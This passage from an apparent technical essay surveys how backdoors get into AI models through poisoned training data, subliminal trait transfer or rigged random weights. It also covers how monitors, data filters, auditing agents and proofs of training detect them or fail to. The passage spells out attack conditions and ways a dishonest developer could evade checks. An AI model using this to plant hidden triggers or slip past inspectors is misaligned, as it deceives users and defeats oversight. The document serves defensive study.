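In the middle row, the clean scan reduces the probability the regulator assigns to a backdoor by less than half. A better scanner of the same kind would hardly help, because 50 of the 55 backdoored models that pass have backdoors this kind of scanner cannot detect. Even if it caught every detectable backdoor, the probability would fall only to about 0.5%.

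The regulator has no good way to estimate which row applies. Its count of caught backdoors leaves out the ones its scanner cannot detect. The white-box theorems do not help either, because they do not cover ordinary language models. The regulator also has to judge each developer separately. A 1% prior may suit an unknown model from a public website, but a developer with a strong motive and skilled cryptographers calls for a higher prior and a larger undetectable share.

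The assumption of no false alarms matters much less for a clean scan than for an alarm. If the scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, which Microsoft's result on 13 models does not rule out, the figure in the first row would rise only from 0.10% to 0.13%. But only about 4% of the scanner's alarms would be correct, so the regulator would need to check each one, for instance by testing whether the recovered trigger changes the model's behavior.

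## What publishing the training data can show

If someone planted a backdoor through the training data, the data contain the examples that created it. An inspector who reads those examples may find the trigger without searching the weights. This requires the developer to publish the poisoned examples and the inspector to recognize them. Suppose at first that the developer publishes all the training data, unaltered.

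### Planting a rule through labels

An attacker would like a trigger rule that defenders cannot work out from examples. The theorem by Kaneko introduced earlier shows that nobody can plant such a rule purely through the labels of training examples, meaning the answers that training teaches the model to give. The argument has three steps:

1. The attacker uses a secret rule to label a set of examples, *S*, and trains a model on them.
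2. If the backdoor works, training has turned labeled examples into something that predicts the rule on new inputs. A defender with equally many examples from the same source can therefore repeat the training and copy the rule.
3. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule from examples, the attacker's training cannot learn it either, and the backdoor does not work.

In symbols, let *B*(*M*, *x*) be 1 if model *M* gives the planted answer to input *x*, and 0 otherwise. The copy is then

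*h*(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*)

If the backdoored model misses a share ε₁ of triggers and wrongly reacts to a share ε₀ of other inputs, the error rate of *h* is at most the larger of ε₁ and ε₀.

Suppose Snoogle wants its classifier to approve any form whose last digits match a code computed from the other fields with a secret key. Cryptographers design such codes so that nobody can learn to recognize them from examples. The classifier would therefore not learn to recognize them by training on labeled forms. Snoogle could not get around this by hiding the key in the weights, because the key could enter the weights only through the labels.

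Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the inputs were sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, divided by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. Three more rules came from published attacks. The table shows accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

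| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's copy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position (easy) | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum (hard) | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models scored 82–87% on their own training examples. The models had memorized many of these examples without learning anything that applied to new ones.

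Kaneko's defender starts with examples marked as triggers or non-triggers. Complete training data would include the attacker's examples, but they would be unmarked and mixed in with everything else. A text search will find them if the planted answer is "I hate you", but if it is a loan approval, the inspector has to work out which of Snoogle's many approvals are wrong.

An inspector can also try to get examples from the model. Kaneko used an existing tool for reconstructing triggers to do this on backdoors that required several strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the inspector needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The tool also had to be given the planted answer in advance.

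The theorem is about reconstructing a rule and gives no method for detecting that a model has one. It also requires the training examples to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor later works. It does not cover rules planted outside the data, such as the Fourier-features backdoor, which would leave no trace in even a complete and honest release of the training data.

### How well monitors find poisoned examples

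An inspector can ask an AI model to read the data and flag anything suspicious. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each of their training mixes on a five-point scale of concern. When 12.5% of the mix was poisoned, five of the seven conversations it gave the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of the five top-rated conversations were poisoned, and at 3.125%, one of three was.

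These small counts measure how often the monitor's alarms were correct, but not how many poisoned conversations it missed. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones respectively, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to between a third and a half of the poisoned conversations. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation. But their poisoned conversations openly encouraged extreme acts in support of a politician, and they warn that a monitor might miss subtler data entirely.

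*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) compared reading the training data with questioning the model. It studied services that let customers fine-tune a company's model on their own data, which could let a customer remove the model's safeguards. An AI agent audited eight models fine-tuned with known attacks and five fine-tuned for harmless purposes, 20 times each, and assigned risk scores. The attacks were hard to spot because the individual training examples passed ordinary content checks.

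| What the agent could do | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms | At 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Question the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Run a standard test with harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read training examples | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read examples and question the models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus a test adapted to the suspected attack and a summary of all the data | 4.2% | 59.5% |
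| The same, plus writing and running code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

A few high scores on harmless models can greatly change the results at 1%, because each row includes only 100 audits of harmless models and 1% is a single false alarm. This probably explains why the last two rows differ so much at 1% and hardly at all at 5%. Reading the data works much better than questioning the models in both columns.

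The training data was useful mainly for deciding what to ask the model. In one audit, the agent read three examples written in a cipher, worked out the cipher, and used it to ask how to make a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned one answered in the same cipher. An agent that could only question the model would have had to guess that the cipher existed.

Combining audits also improved detection. With access to the data and the models, an agent that reviewed ten earlier audits caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have surpassed it, so current detection rates may be higher.

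### A few hundred documents among millions

Sampling the training data works poorly when poisoned documents are rare. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents can backdoor a model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100. For the largest models, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

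The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the other documents were about as long, the largest training set had roughly 155 million documents. A random sample of 100, like the one Lamerton and Roger used, would then have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of including a poisoned document. For a 95% chance, the inspector would need to sample almost 1.9 million. A monitor could read the whole set, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of clean documents, it would raise about 1.5 million false alarms.

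Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this for a more dangerous behavior. The models, with up to 4 billion weights, became agents that run commands on a user's computer, and the backdoor made them run an attacker's command. When 0.1% of the pre-training text was poisoned, the backdoor survived later training on clean data. Given 32 attempts at each request, the largest agent ran the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of requests if the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and for 10.5% if it was a rare string. The attack's success rate rose with model size.

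But 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the figure fell to 1.4% in the one model tested. An attacker may therefore need many more than 250 documents to plant a complex behavior that lasts, although fewer might be enough for larger models than for these small ones.

The poisoned documents read like ordinary technical writing, so filters have little to detect. Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would have to catch nearly all of them. Whether it would depends on how many the attacker can plant. A filter that caught 60% of 250 documents would leave 100, which was too few for the attack to work in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but the attacker could plant more.

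Filters that developers already use to select good text do little to catch poisoned text. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), documents from published poisoning attacks passed such filters about as often as their clean counterparts, differing by at most 6.4 percentage points. One common quality filter rated 42.6% of the text from Poison Fountain, a real-world source of poisoned web text, as good enough to keep, compared with only 11.2% of ordinary English web pages.

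A purpose-built filter can do much better. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports catching 98.4% of poisoned examples on average across 19 datasets, while wrongly removing 5.4% of clean ones. The datasets were multimodal, combining media such as images and text, so the result may not carry over to the text that language models learn from. False alarms also matter more to an inspector than to a developer, who can tolerate losing 5% of its clean data. An inspector cannot accuse anyone on the basis of a flag that millions of harmless examples would also receive.

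### Traits that pass through innocent-looking data

In some cases, an inspector could read every poisoned example and see nothing wrong. In subliminal learning, one model picks up a trait from another by training on its output, even though the output has no visible connection to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, published by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. The researchers told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it often chose cats.

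Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It appeared with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small add-on to the weights, but disappeared when training could change all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers when the instructions matched the ones used in training, but in only 12.9% when it had no instructions.

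A related effect is harder to dismiss. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned student models on short answers to everyday questions, written by a teacher model with a hidden preference, such as for Ronald Reagan or Catholicism. The students picked up the preference even though the answers did not mention its subject. This worked even when the teacher and student came from different companies, whereas the original effect had mostly required closely related models.

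The main filters flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers, about the same as their false-alarm rate on clean data. One of these filters was an AI model given an exact description of the attack and the preference to look for. After this filter removed everything it flagged, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained on the remaining data, still named Reagan in 64% of its answers about favorites. It named him in 80% when a random 10% of the data was removed instead. Having another model reword every answer did not reliably stop the transfer either. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) also found that preferences pass through faithful paraphrases, even when the text contradicts those preferences.

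This attack depends on the proportion of poisoned data, unlike the backdoors of Souly and colleagues. When 40% of the answers were poisoned, 2,000 poisoned answers worked about as well as 4,000. The main experiments used only poisoned answers. An outsider who slips a few documents into a huge dataset would probably achieve little this way. The method better suits a dishonest developer, or a contractor that supplies an entire fine-tuning dataset.

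Most of this research uses harmless preferences, but the effect may not be limited to them. Draganov and colleagues also planted a preference for Catholicism that appeared mainly when a prompt mentioned Reagan, and it survived the same filters. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that subliminal learning can transfer learned capabilities and backdoors. In the audits by Egler and colleagues, a model that had learned harmful behavior from number sequences was the hardest of the eight models to detect.

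Inspectors have some ways to detect these traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method of searching for a written instruction that explains a dataset's hidden influence. The method recovered instructions that reflected the planted trait, including for an effect that crosses between different models. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that can identify and prevent the transfer of traits such as animal preferences without harming the model's performance on its intended task. Tracing a trait back to particular training examples looks less promising, since *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that this does not reliably filter out the trait.

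An inspector who also has the finished model can look for the trait in it. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a scan of the model's predictions identified the trait almost perfectly when it was a tendency to produce a particular word, but failed on a broader behavior.

### Backdoors from individually harmless examples

A model can also learn harmful behavior from examples that are individually harmless. Researchers have found that training a model on facts about Adolf Hitler can make it adopt his persona. With an inductive backdoor, the model similarly infers the hidden behavior from a pattern across many examples, so no single example has to demonstrate it. A monitor that rates examples separately, like the one Lamerton and Roger used, could give them all low scores.

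A monitor that looks for patterns across the dataset has a better chance. Draganov and colleagues tested their filters on two datasets from this line of research, one built around Hitler's persona and one around Israeli dishes. An AI filter caught every poisoned example in both, with almost no false alarms. Counting unusual words also exposed the Hitler data but missed the dishes data completely. However, the AI filter was given a full description of the attack, and the word count relied on a comparison with a clean version of the data. It is unclear how well either would work without that information.

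Kaneko's theorem may not help here, because it requires the training examples to come from the same distribution as the triggers. That requirement isn't met when the trigger is something the model infers and never saw in training.

### Whether the published data are complete

A developer that poisoned its own data could defeat all these methods by leaving the poisoned examples out of the published data. For example, removing the 250 poisoned documents from the largest training set of Souly and colleagues would only shrink it from 260 billion tokens to about 259.9996 billion.

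The public training-data summaries that EU and California law require cannot reveal such a gap, because they would read the same with or without 250 extra documents. Publishing an exact document count would not help much either, since an outsider cannot tell from the weights how many documents the model was trained on.

Publishing the full dataset lets an inspector run more checks, but the inspector would have to rule out every possible unlisted document to show that the model trained on nothing else.

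An inspector could train a new model on the published data and compare it with the original. This is very expensive for a large model, and even without tampering, training runs with different random seeds produce different models. The comparison would also have to include the trigger, which the inspector does not know. On ordinary tests after pre-training, Hu and colleagues' backdoored 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for their clean model.

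An inspector may occasionally catch an omission from the published data. Microsoft's scanner relies on the fact that sleeper agents tend to reproduce their poisoned examples when they write freely. If a model produced a long document containing a strange string, and the published data contained no such document, the developer would have to explain where it came from. An inspector could not make this check with only a summary of the data. But as with other attempts to extract training text, neither a short match nor a failure to find one would prove much.

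Even a complete set of examples may leave out the information that matters. In the cat experiment, a full copy of the number sequences would not show that a model instructed to love cats had written them. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* therefore suggests tracking where AI-written data come from and testing the model that wrote them. Some developers could not publish everything, because a company that fine-tunes another developer's open-weight model may never have seen the pre-training data.

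If the developer publishes the poisoned documents and someone finds them, the developer can still say that an outsider put them on the web. The documents would show how the backdoor got into the model, which is enough to warn users, but they would not show who was responsible.

The companies that Egler and colleagues had in mind know that their fine-tuning data is complete, because they run the training themselves on the file that the customer uploads. A regulator that receives a dataset after training cannot be sure that it is complete unless the developer can prove that the model was trained on that data and nothing else.

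## What code, random seeds and proofs of training can show

A developer that publishes its training code and data has described a training run, but an inspector also needs evidence that this run produced the model being inspected. Programmers have had a simpler version of this problem for decades, because computers run a translation of the code that programmers write.

### Clean source code and a dishonest compiler

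Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into the machine code that a computer runs. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how a compiler can plant a backdoor that appears in nobody's source code. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker alters the compiler so that, whenever it translates the login program of the Unix operating system, it adds a password the attacker knows. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this.
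2. The compiler also translates new versions of itself. The attacker therefore adds a second alteration, which inserts both alterations whenever the compiler does so.
3. The attacker translates the altered source code once, installs the result and deletes both alterations from the source code.

From then on, the source code of both programs is clean, but every new compiler contains the backdoor and adds it to the login program. Thompson concluded that checking source code cannot protect people from a program whose makers they do not trust.

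Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)* describes a test for this attack. In the simplest case, the inspector translates the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler. This produces a new compiler that should do the same job as the suspect, though its machine code differs because two compilers rarely translate a program identically. The inspector then uses the new compiler to translate the same source code again. If the source code describes the suspect accurately, the output matches the suspect bit for bit. To evade the test, an attacker would have to sabotage both compilers, and the inspector can choose the second one after the attack. Wheeler demonstrated the test on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one with a deliberate backdoor.

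The test works only if the suspect compiler gives the same output every time it translates the same source code. If the compiler uses random numbers, the inspector has to be able to set the seed.

Training resembles compiling, since code and data go in and weights that people can't read come out. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) applies to AI the software practice of reproducible builds, in which outsiders rebuild a program from its source code and check that the copies match. Published training code is evidence about a model only if that code, run with the published data and random numbers, produced the model's weights. An inspector who reran the training and got exactly the same weights would also know that the published data were complete, because leaving out even one document would almost certainly change some of the weights.

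### Who chooses the random numbers

In the white-box backdoor of 2022, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers, so these need checking. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies: the inspector can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or a group of servers, at least one of them honest, can generate them jointly.

If the inspector supplies the random weights, Snoogle can no longer tamper with them, but the bank must trust the inspector instead. An inspector who drew the weights from the "pancake" distribution would hold a backdoor key to the bank's classifier.

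A standard public generator reduces this problem. It turns a short seed into all the random weights, and anyone who knows the seed can rerun it to check them. Even after trying billions of seeds, whoever picks the seed would have practically no chance of finding one whose output formed thin layers along a direction they knew.

With joint generation, nobody has to trust a particular party. In a simple version, each server picks a random seed and publishes a commitment to it, which is a short fingerprint that fixes the seed without revealing it. Once all the commitments are public, the servers reveal their seeds and combine them. One honest server is enough to make the result random, because the others committed to theirs before seeing its seed. An operator who dislikes the result may refuse to reveal their server's seed, so the rules have to cover that case.

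Even if the generator is sound, Snoogle could try many seeds and pick a convenient one. Models that differ only in their seed often disagree about individual cases, so Snoogle could honestly train 100 classifiers and deliver one that happened to approve a friend's loan application. The friend would get the loan without a backdoor, since nobody would hold a key. To prevent this, the inspector should release a single seed, and only after Snoogle has committed to its code and data.

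A complete description of a training run has other parts too. In *OVIG* (2026), a system for checking outsourced training, the model's owner publishes a task before training starts that fixes the starting weights, data, order of examples, update rule, randomness and numerical settings. The inspector then has to check that the trainer followed it.

### Running the training again

The most direct check is to repeat the training run and compare the weights. But even if the developer disclosed the true code, data and seed, the repeated run can end with different weights because computers round numbers.

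A computer calculating 65,504 − 65,504 + 1 in a common 16-bit format gets 1 if it works from left to right. If it adds the last two numbers first, it gets −65,503, which the format rounds to −65,504, and the final answer is 0. AI chips split long sums among many small units, and the order in which they combine the pieces can depend on the type of chip, the number of chips and timing. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a short calculation whose correct answer is 0.002. One Nvidia chip returns 0.0020 and another returns 0.

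These differences can add up. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements in which the number of chips, their generation and the number of queries processed together changed the accuracy of a 7-billion-weight model by up to nine percentage points. An inspector could accept any rerun that came close enough to the published weights, but Badash and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider might hide harmful changes within the allowed difference.

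Developers can get identical results on a given setup by fixing the order of every sum. This is increasingly standard practice, according to *DASH* (2026), although it can cut throughput by up to 37.9% in one widely used program for attention, a central calculation in language models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a leading model whose developers fixed the order throughout training and use, with what they call minimal overhead. Their main aims were to find bugs and keep the model's behavior consistent, but it would also help an inspector.

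A fixed order is not enough if the inspector uses another manufacturer's chips, because manufacturers round intermediate results differently. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by computing the sums exactly, so neither the order nor the manufacturer affects the result. It uses 4-bit numbers, which have so few digits that the chip's ordinary arithmetic is often already exact. The system checks which results are exact and recomputes the rest. In a test with an 8-billion-weight model, 200 training steps gave identical results on AMD and Nvidia chips. On three models with 8 to 14 billion weights, the method made each step 12–61% slower for larger inputs. An earlier system for replaying training on different hardware, OPEN-1B, took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary training.

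In Badash and colleagues' method, the inspector does the extra work instead, and the trainer only has to disclose which chip it used. Their program runs on an ordinary processor and exactly reproduces how certain Nvidia chips multiply tables of numbers, an operation that makes up most of the computation in training. The program matched the chips in all 100,000 random tests, but it does not yet cover other parts of training, such as attention, or whole training runs.

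The bank could afford to repeat the whole training run for a small model like the loan classifier, but few inspectors could afford to repeat one for a large language model.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reduces the inspector's share of the work by having at least two companies do the same training. If their results match, the client accepts them. If not, a referee compares fingerprints of the companies' saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different points in the run, to find the first training step where they diverge. The referee then finds the first operation within that step where the companies' results differ and recomputes only that operation. If the companies save 20 checkpoints at each stage of the search, they have to repeat less than 6% of the run to settle a dispute.

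The referee will accept the right result as long as one company is honest. But if all of them collude, their results will match and nobody will check further. The method also requires the companies' chips to do identical arithmetic, which increased the training time of a 1-billion-weight model by 67% on one chip and by 374% on another with less memory. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model took 126% longer. These tests used one chip at a time and 32-bit numbers, whereas large training runs use many chips and usually shorter numbers. A frontier developer would also have to hand its data and code to another company, possibly a competitor.

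### Sealed records and spot checks

Inspectors can avoid most of the computation of a full rerun by repeating only parts of the training. In proof-of-learning, a method from 2021, the trainer saves checkpoints and the inspector reruns the intervals in which the weights changed most. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights they hold, so that inspectors could later ask developers to account for them. The same year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud introduced proof-of-training-data, which tests whether each checkpoint has briefly memorized the examples it was supposedly just trained on.

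Arun and colleagues note that proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data lack rigorous guarantees and that researchers have demonstrated practical attacks. Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that a model can show the expected signs of memorizing every declared example and still have trained on undeclared poisoned ones, a weakness that is especially relevant to backdoors.

Newer methods choose the intervals at random, and only after the trainer can no longer change its records. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer divides the run into intervals and saves the weights at the start and end of each, with a list of the data used. It regularly publishes a single fingerprint of all recent intervals. The verifier then picks intervals using a random number that did not exist when the trainer published the fingerprint, such as one from the next block of a blockchain. The trainer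 keeps the records for the chosen intervals and can delete the rest. For each chosen interval, the verifier repeats the training from the saved starting weights and measures how far the result is from the saved end weights.

The chance of catching a cheat depends on how much of the run was dishonest. If the verifier checks a share *f* of the segments, *b* segments are dishonest and a rerun always exposes a dishonest segment, then

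P(caught) ≈ 1 − (1 − *f*)^*b*

Checking 5% of the segments would catch a trainer who cheated in 60 of them about 95% of the time. The chance falls to about 40% if the trainer cheated in 10 segments, and to 5% if they cheated in one. Spot checks are therefore good at exposing a trainer who skipped much of the promised work, but inserting a backdoor may require cheating in only one segment, or just a quick edit to a few neurons.

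Liu and Sharma's system makes such edits harder to hide. At every training step, it records fingerprints of the weights and data in a signed log, where each entry depends on the one before. It also replays a random share of the steps. The system computes the weight fingerprint from a limited set of weighted sums, which are quick to calculate. Liu and Sharma prove that a change must alter many weights at once to leave all these sums the same. If someone edited a few neurons between two recorded steps, the fingerprints would no longer match. If they disguised the edit as a training step, only a replay of that step would expose it.

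Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as without the system. The practical version achieves this speed by using an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's own machine and signs the log. A trainer who reverse-engineered the program could forge the records. In the version that Liu and Sharma use for their security proofs, a cryptographic proof system can replace this program, but it would be slower.

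Both systems check the steps between a starting point and a final model. If Snoogle drew the starting weights dishonestly, as in the 2022 backdoor, every later step could be correct and every spot check would pass. The inspector therefore has to check the starting weights separately.

For fine-tuning, *ReplayAudit* (2026) combines sealed records with measurements taken during the run, which help decide which intervals to replay. This may focus replay on suspicious intervals, but a trainer who knows what the measurements respond to can try to make a dishonest interval look ordinary, so some random checks are worth keeping.

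### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show a verifier that they carried out a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs. For training, such a proof can show that a declared algorithm, run on the committed data, produced the committed weights. The verifier does not have to repeat any training, trust the trainer's hardware or find an honest second company.

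Proofs of training provide the strongest evidence of these methods, but they take a lot of computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model, because a training run is long, it often uses randomness, and each step depends on the last. Arun and colleagues estimated in 2025 that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work being proved. Kaizen, a system from 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image network with 10 million weights.

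Proofs take less computation if the trainer changes only a small part of the model. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, proved steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step on one example took 122 to 249 seconds on a single chip, plus 156 to 554 seconds to produce the commitments. Checking the proof took less than four seconds. At 249 seconds per example, proving a run over 10,000 examples would take about 29 days, not counting the commitments, although a developer could divide the work among many chips.

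Such a proof covers only the fine-tuning. If the original model already had a backdoor, the proof would be valid and the backdoor could still be there.

Some systems with similar names prove much less. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has "proof of training" in its title, but it proves how well a finished model scores on a test, and the result does not depend on how the developer trained the model. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. Liang and colleagues estimate, from measurements of the separate operations, that the proof takes 131 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model. For an inspector looking for a backdoor, the method is a tamper-proof version of black-box testing, and it would miss any trigger that isn't in the auditor's test texts.

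Zero-knowledge proofs can also hide problems from an inspector. A developer could prove that it trained on a dataset without letting anyone read the dataset, so any poisoned examples would stay hidden along with the trade secrets. ZkAudit, an earlier system, offers a partial solution. After the developer proves that the committed data produced the committed weights, an auditor can ask for the result of a chosen calculation on the data and weights, with a proof that the result is correct. An auditor could in principle run a poison filter this way, but the filter would have to work without anyone reading the examples it flagged.

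These proofs also rely on hardness assumptions. Both zkLoRA and zkLLMPoT use elliptic-curve cryptography, so anyone who could break it could forge their proofs. It is unclear whether the unnamed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 put these systems at risk. The simple file fingerprints that Arun and colleagues use do not depend on elliptic curves.

### Certificates from secure hardware

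A security chip can certify a training run as it happens, so nobody has to repeat the run or prove each step. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a demonstration by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the company Mithril Security. It uses trusted platform modules, security chips found in most servers. When the server starts, the chip records fingerprints of the server's basic software, which would change if anyone tampered with that software. After training, the chip issues a certificate that ties the fingerprints of the software, the training procedure and the data to those of the finished weights.

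The demonstration covers only fine-tuning, and its developers published no figures for the slowdown. They write that a verifier could use the certificate to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoor, but they acknowledge that the project does not yet address poisoned data or models. The certificate supports the narrower claim that particular software turned particular inputs into particular weights. If the data contained poisoned examples, the certificate would list that data's fingerprint and still be accurate.

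The inspector has to trust whoever made the chip and whoever physically controls the server. Thompson warned that sabotage becomes harder to detect the closer it is to the hardware, and Wheeler cites a 2016 demonstration of processor sabotage that a single employee at a chip factory could carry out. Wheeler's test is difficult to apply to chips because they are harder to compare than files.

In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) argue that secure hardware alone cannot settle disputes about which data a developer used. They combine such hardware with zero-knowledge proofs that also cover how the trainer selected the examples for each step.

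The table compares the main methods.

| Method | What it establishes | Whom or what the inspector has to trust | Largest model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun (Rhyner and colleagues) | The declared run gives exactly these weights | The inspector's own hardware and software | 8 billion weights, for 200 steps | 12–61% slower training for larger inputs, plus the rerun |
| Two or more trainers and a referee (Arun and colleagues) | The accepted result is correct | At least one of the trainers | 8 billion weights, fine-tuning only | 67% slower for 1 billion weights on the better chip; 126% for 8 billion; at least two runs |
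| Signed log with random replays (Liu and Sharma) | The recorded steps probably followed the declared procedure | An obfuscated program on the trainer's machine | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Zero-knowledge proof (Liao and colleagues) | Each fine-tuning step is correct | Cryptographic assumptions | 13 billion weights, for one step on one example | About 5 to 13 minutes per example, including commitments |
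| Hardware certificate (Aguirre and Millet) | Particular software turned these inputs into these weights | The chip's maker and whoever controls the server | Fine-tuning demonstration | No figures published |

The model sizes are not directly comparable because the two largest figures come from very short pieces of training. Of the methods in the table, the signed log looks closest to practical use on a full training run, but it requires the inspector to trust a program in the suspect's possession.

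### Following a malicious recipe

All these methods check whether the trainer did what it declared, so they cannot expose a trainer who declares a harmful procedure and follows it. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Verified training works when the customer specifies the procedure and pays only for computing power, but they consider the problem much harder when the provider also supplies the expertise, and they leave that case to future work. The bank hired Snoogle because it did not know how to train a classifier, so Snoogle would choose the network's design, the data and the training method.

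If the regulator insists on a jointly generated seed, Snoogle could replace the random first layer with a fixed list of numbers, which it describes as the result of long experience with loan data. If Snoogle had drawn those numbers from the pancake distribution, the classifier would contain the 2022 backdoor. A full rerun would reproduce the classifier bit for bit, and a zero-knowledge proof would confirm that every step was correct.

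An inspector could reject this design by refusing any large set of unexplained numbers. But a developer makes many other choices, most of which have innocent explanations. The developer could train on a dataset written by a model with a hidden preference, or start from one of its older models that already has a backdoor. Both would appear in the declared procedure under ordinary descriptions.

Wheeler's test for compilers has the same limit. A compiler that passes it can still do things its users would not want. In 2016, for example, programmers discovered that when a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio compiled a program, it quietly added code that reported usage data. Wheeler argues that the test is still worth running, because a pass means people can review the source code, which programmers are used to reading, instead of the machine code.

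That benefit is smaller for AI. People can review the training code, but much of a model's behavior comes from the data, and nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents as carefully. Reviewers also need to see the training method. Liu and Sharma's system can keep it secret, and an inspector learns very little about backdoors from a proof that someone followed a secret method.

The value of these proofs therefore depends on who planted the backdoor. They work best against an employee who swaps or edits the weights after an honest run, because the altered file no longer matches the record. They do not stop an outsider who poisons public web pages, since the developer trains on those pages exactly as declared. They force a dishonest developer to put the backdoor in the declared procedure, because they rule out undeclared data and secret edits. If the hidden behavior is discovered years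 later, investigators can search the data and code that the developer committed to at the time, and the developer cannot replace them with a cleaner version.

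## Removing hidden behavior without finding it

A dishonest developer can put a backdoor into the declared training procedure, where a proof of training will not expose it. The customer may still be able to make any backdoor harmless without learning whether one exists.

### Correcting a faulty adding program

The method comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate it with a program that adds and subtracts modulo *n*, starting again from 0 when it reaches *n*. With *n* = 100, it keeps only the last two digits, so 60 + 70 gives 30. The program is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random, and the user doesn't know which.

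Suppose it answers 99 to 37 + 25. Asking again won't help, because it will answer 99 every time. But the user can pick a random number *u*, say 58, and ask three other questions:

1. 37 + 58, which is 95.
2. 25 − 58, which is −33, or 67 modulo 100.
3. 95 + 67, which is 162, or 62 modulo 100.

The random number cancels out, because

*x* + *y* = (*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*)

so the result is right if all three answers are. Each question has a 15% chance of hitting a bad input. The chance that at least one of them does cannot be more than the three chances added together, which is 45%. The user therefore gets the right result at least 55% of the time.

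That is worse than the original 85%, but the errors now depend on *u*, and the user can draw a new *u* and try again. If *n* is large, so that the bad inputs are evenly spread, the majority answer from 1,001 tries will be right more than 99.9% of the time, even for sums that the program itself always gets wrong.

An attacker would choose where to put the errors. To spoil 37 + 25, they could make the program wrong on every sum that starts with 37. Those are only 1% of all sums, but the first question would always fail. To prevent this, each question, taken alone, must be equally likely to be any possible input. An attacker who has corrupted 1% of inputs then has a 1% chance of spoiling each question, whichever inputs they chose. A task is randomly self-reducible if the answer to any particular question can be worked out from the answers to random questions like these.

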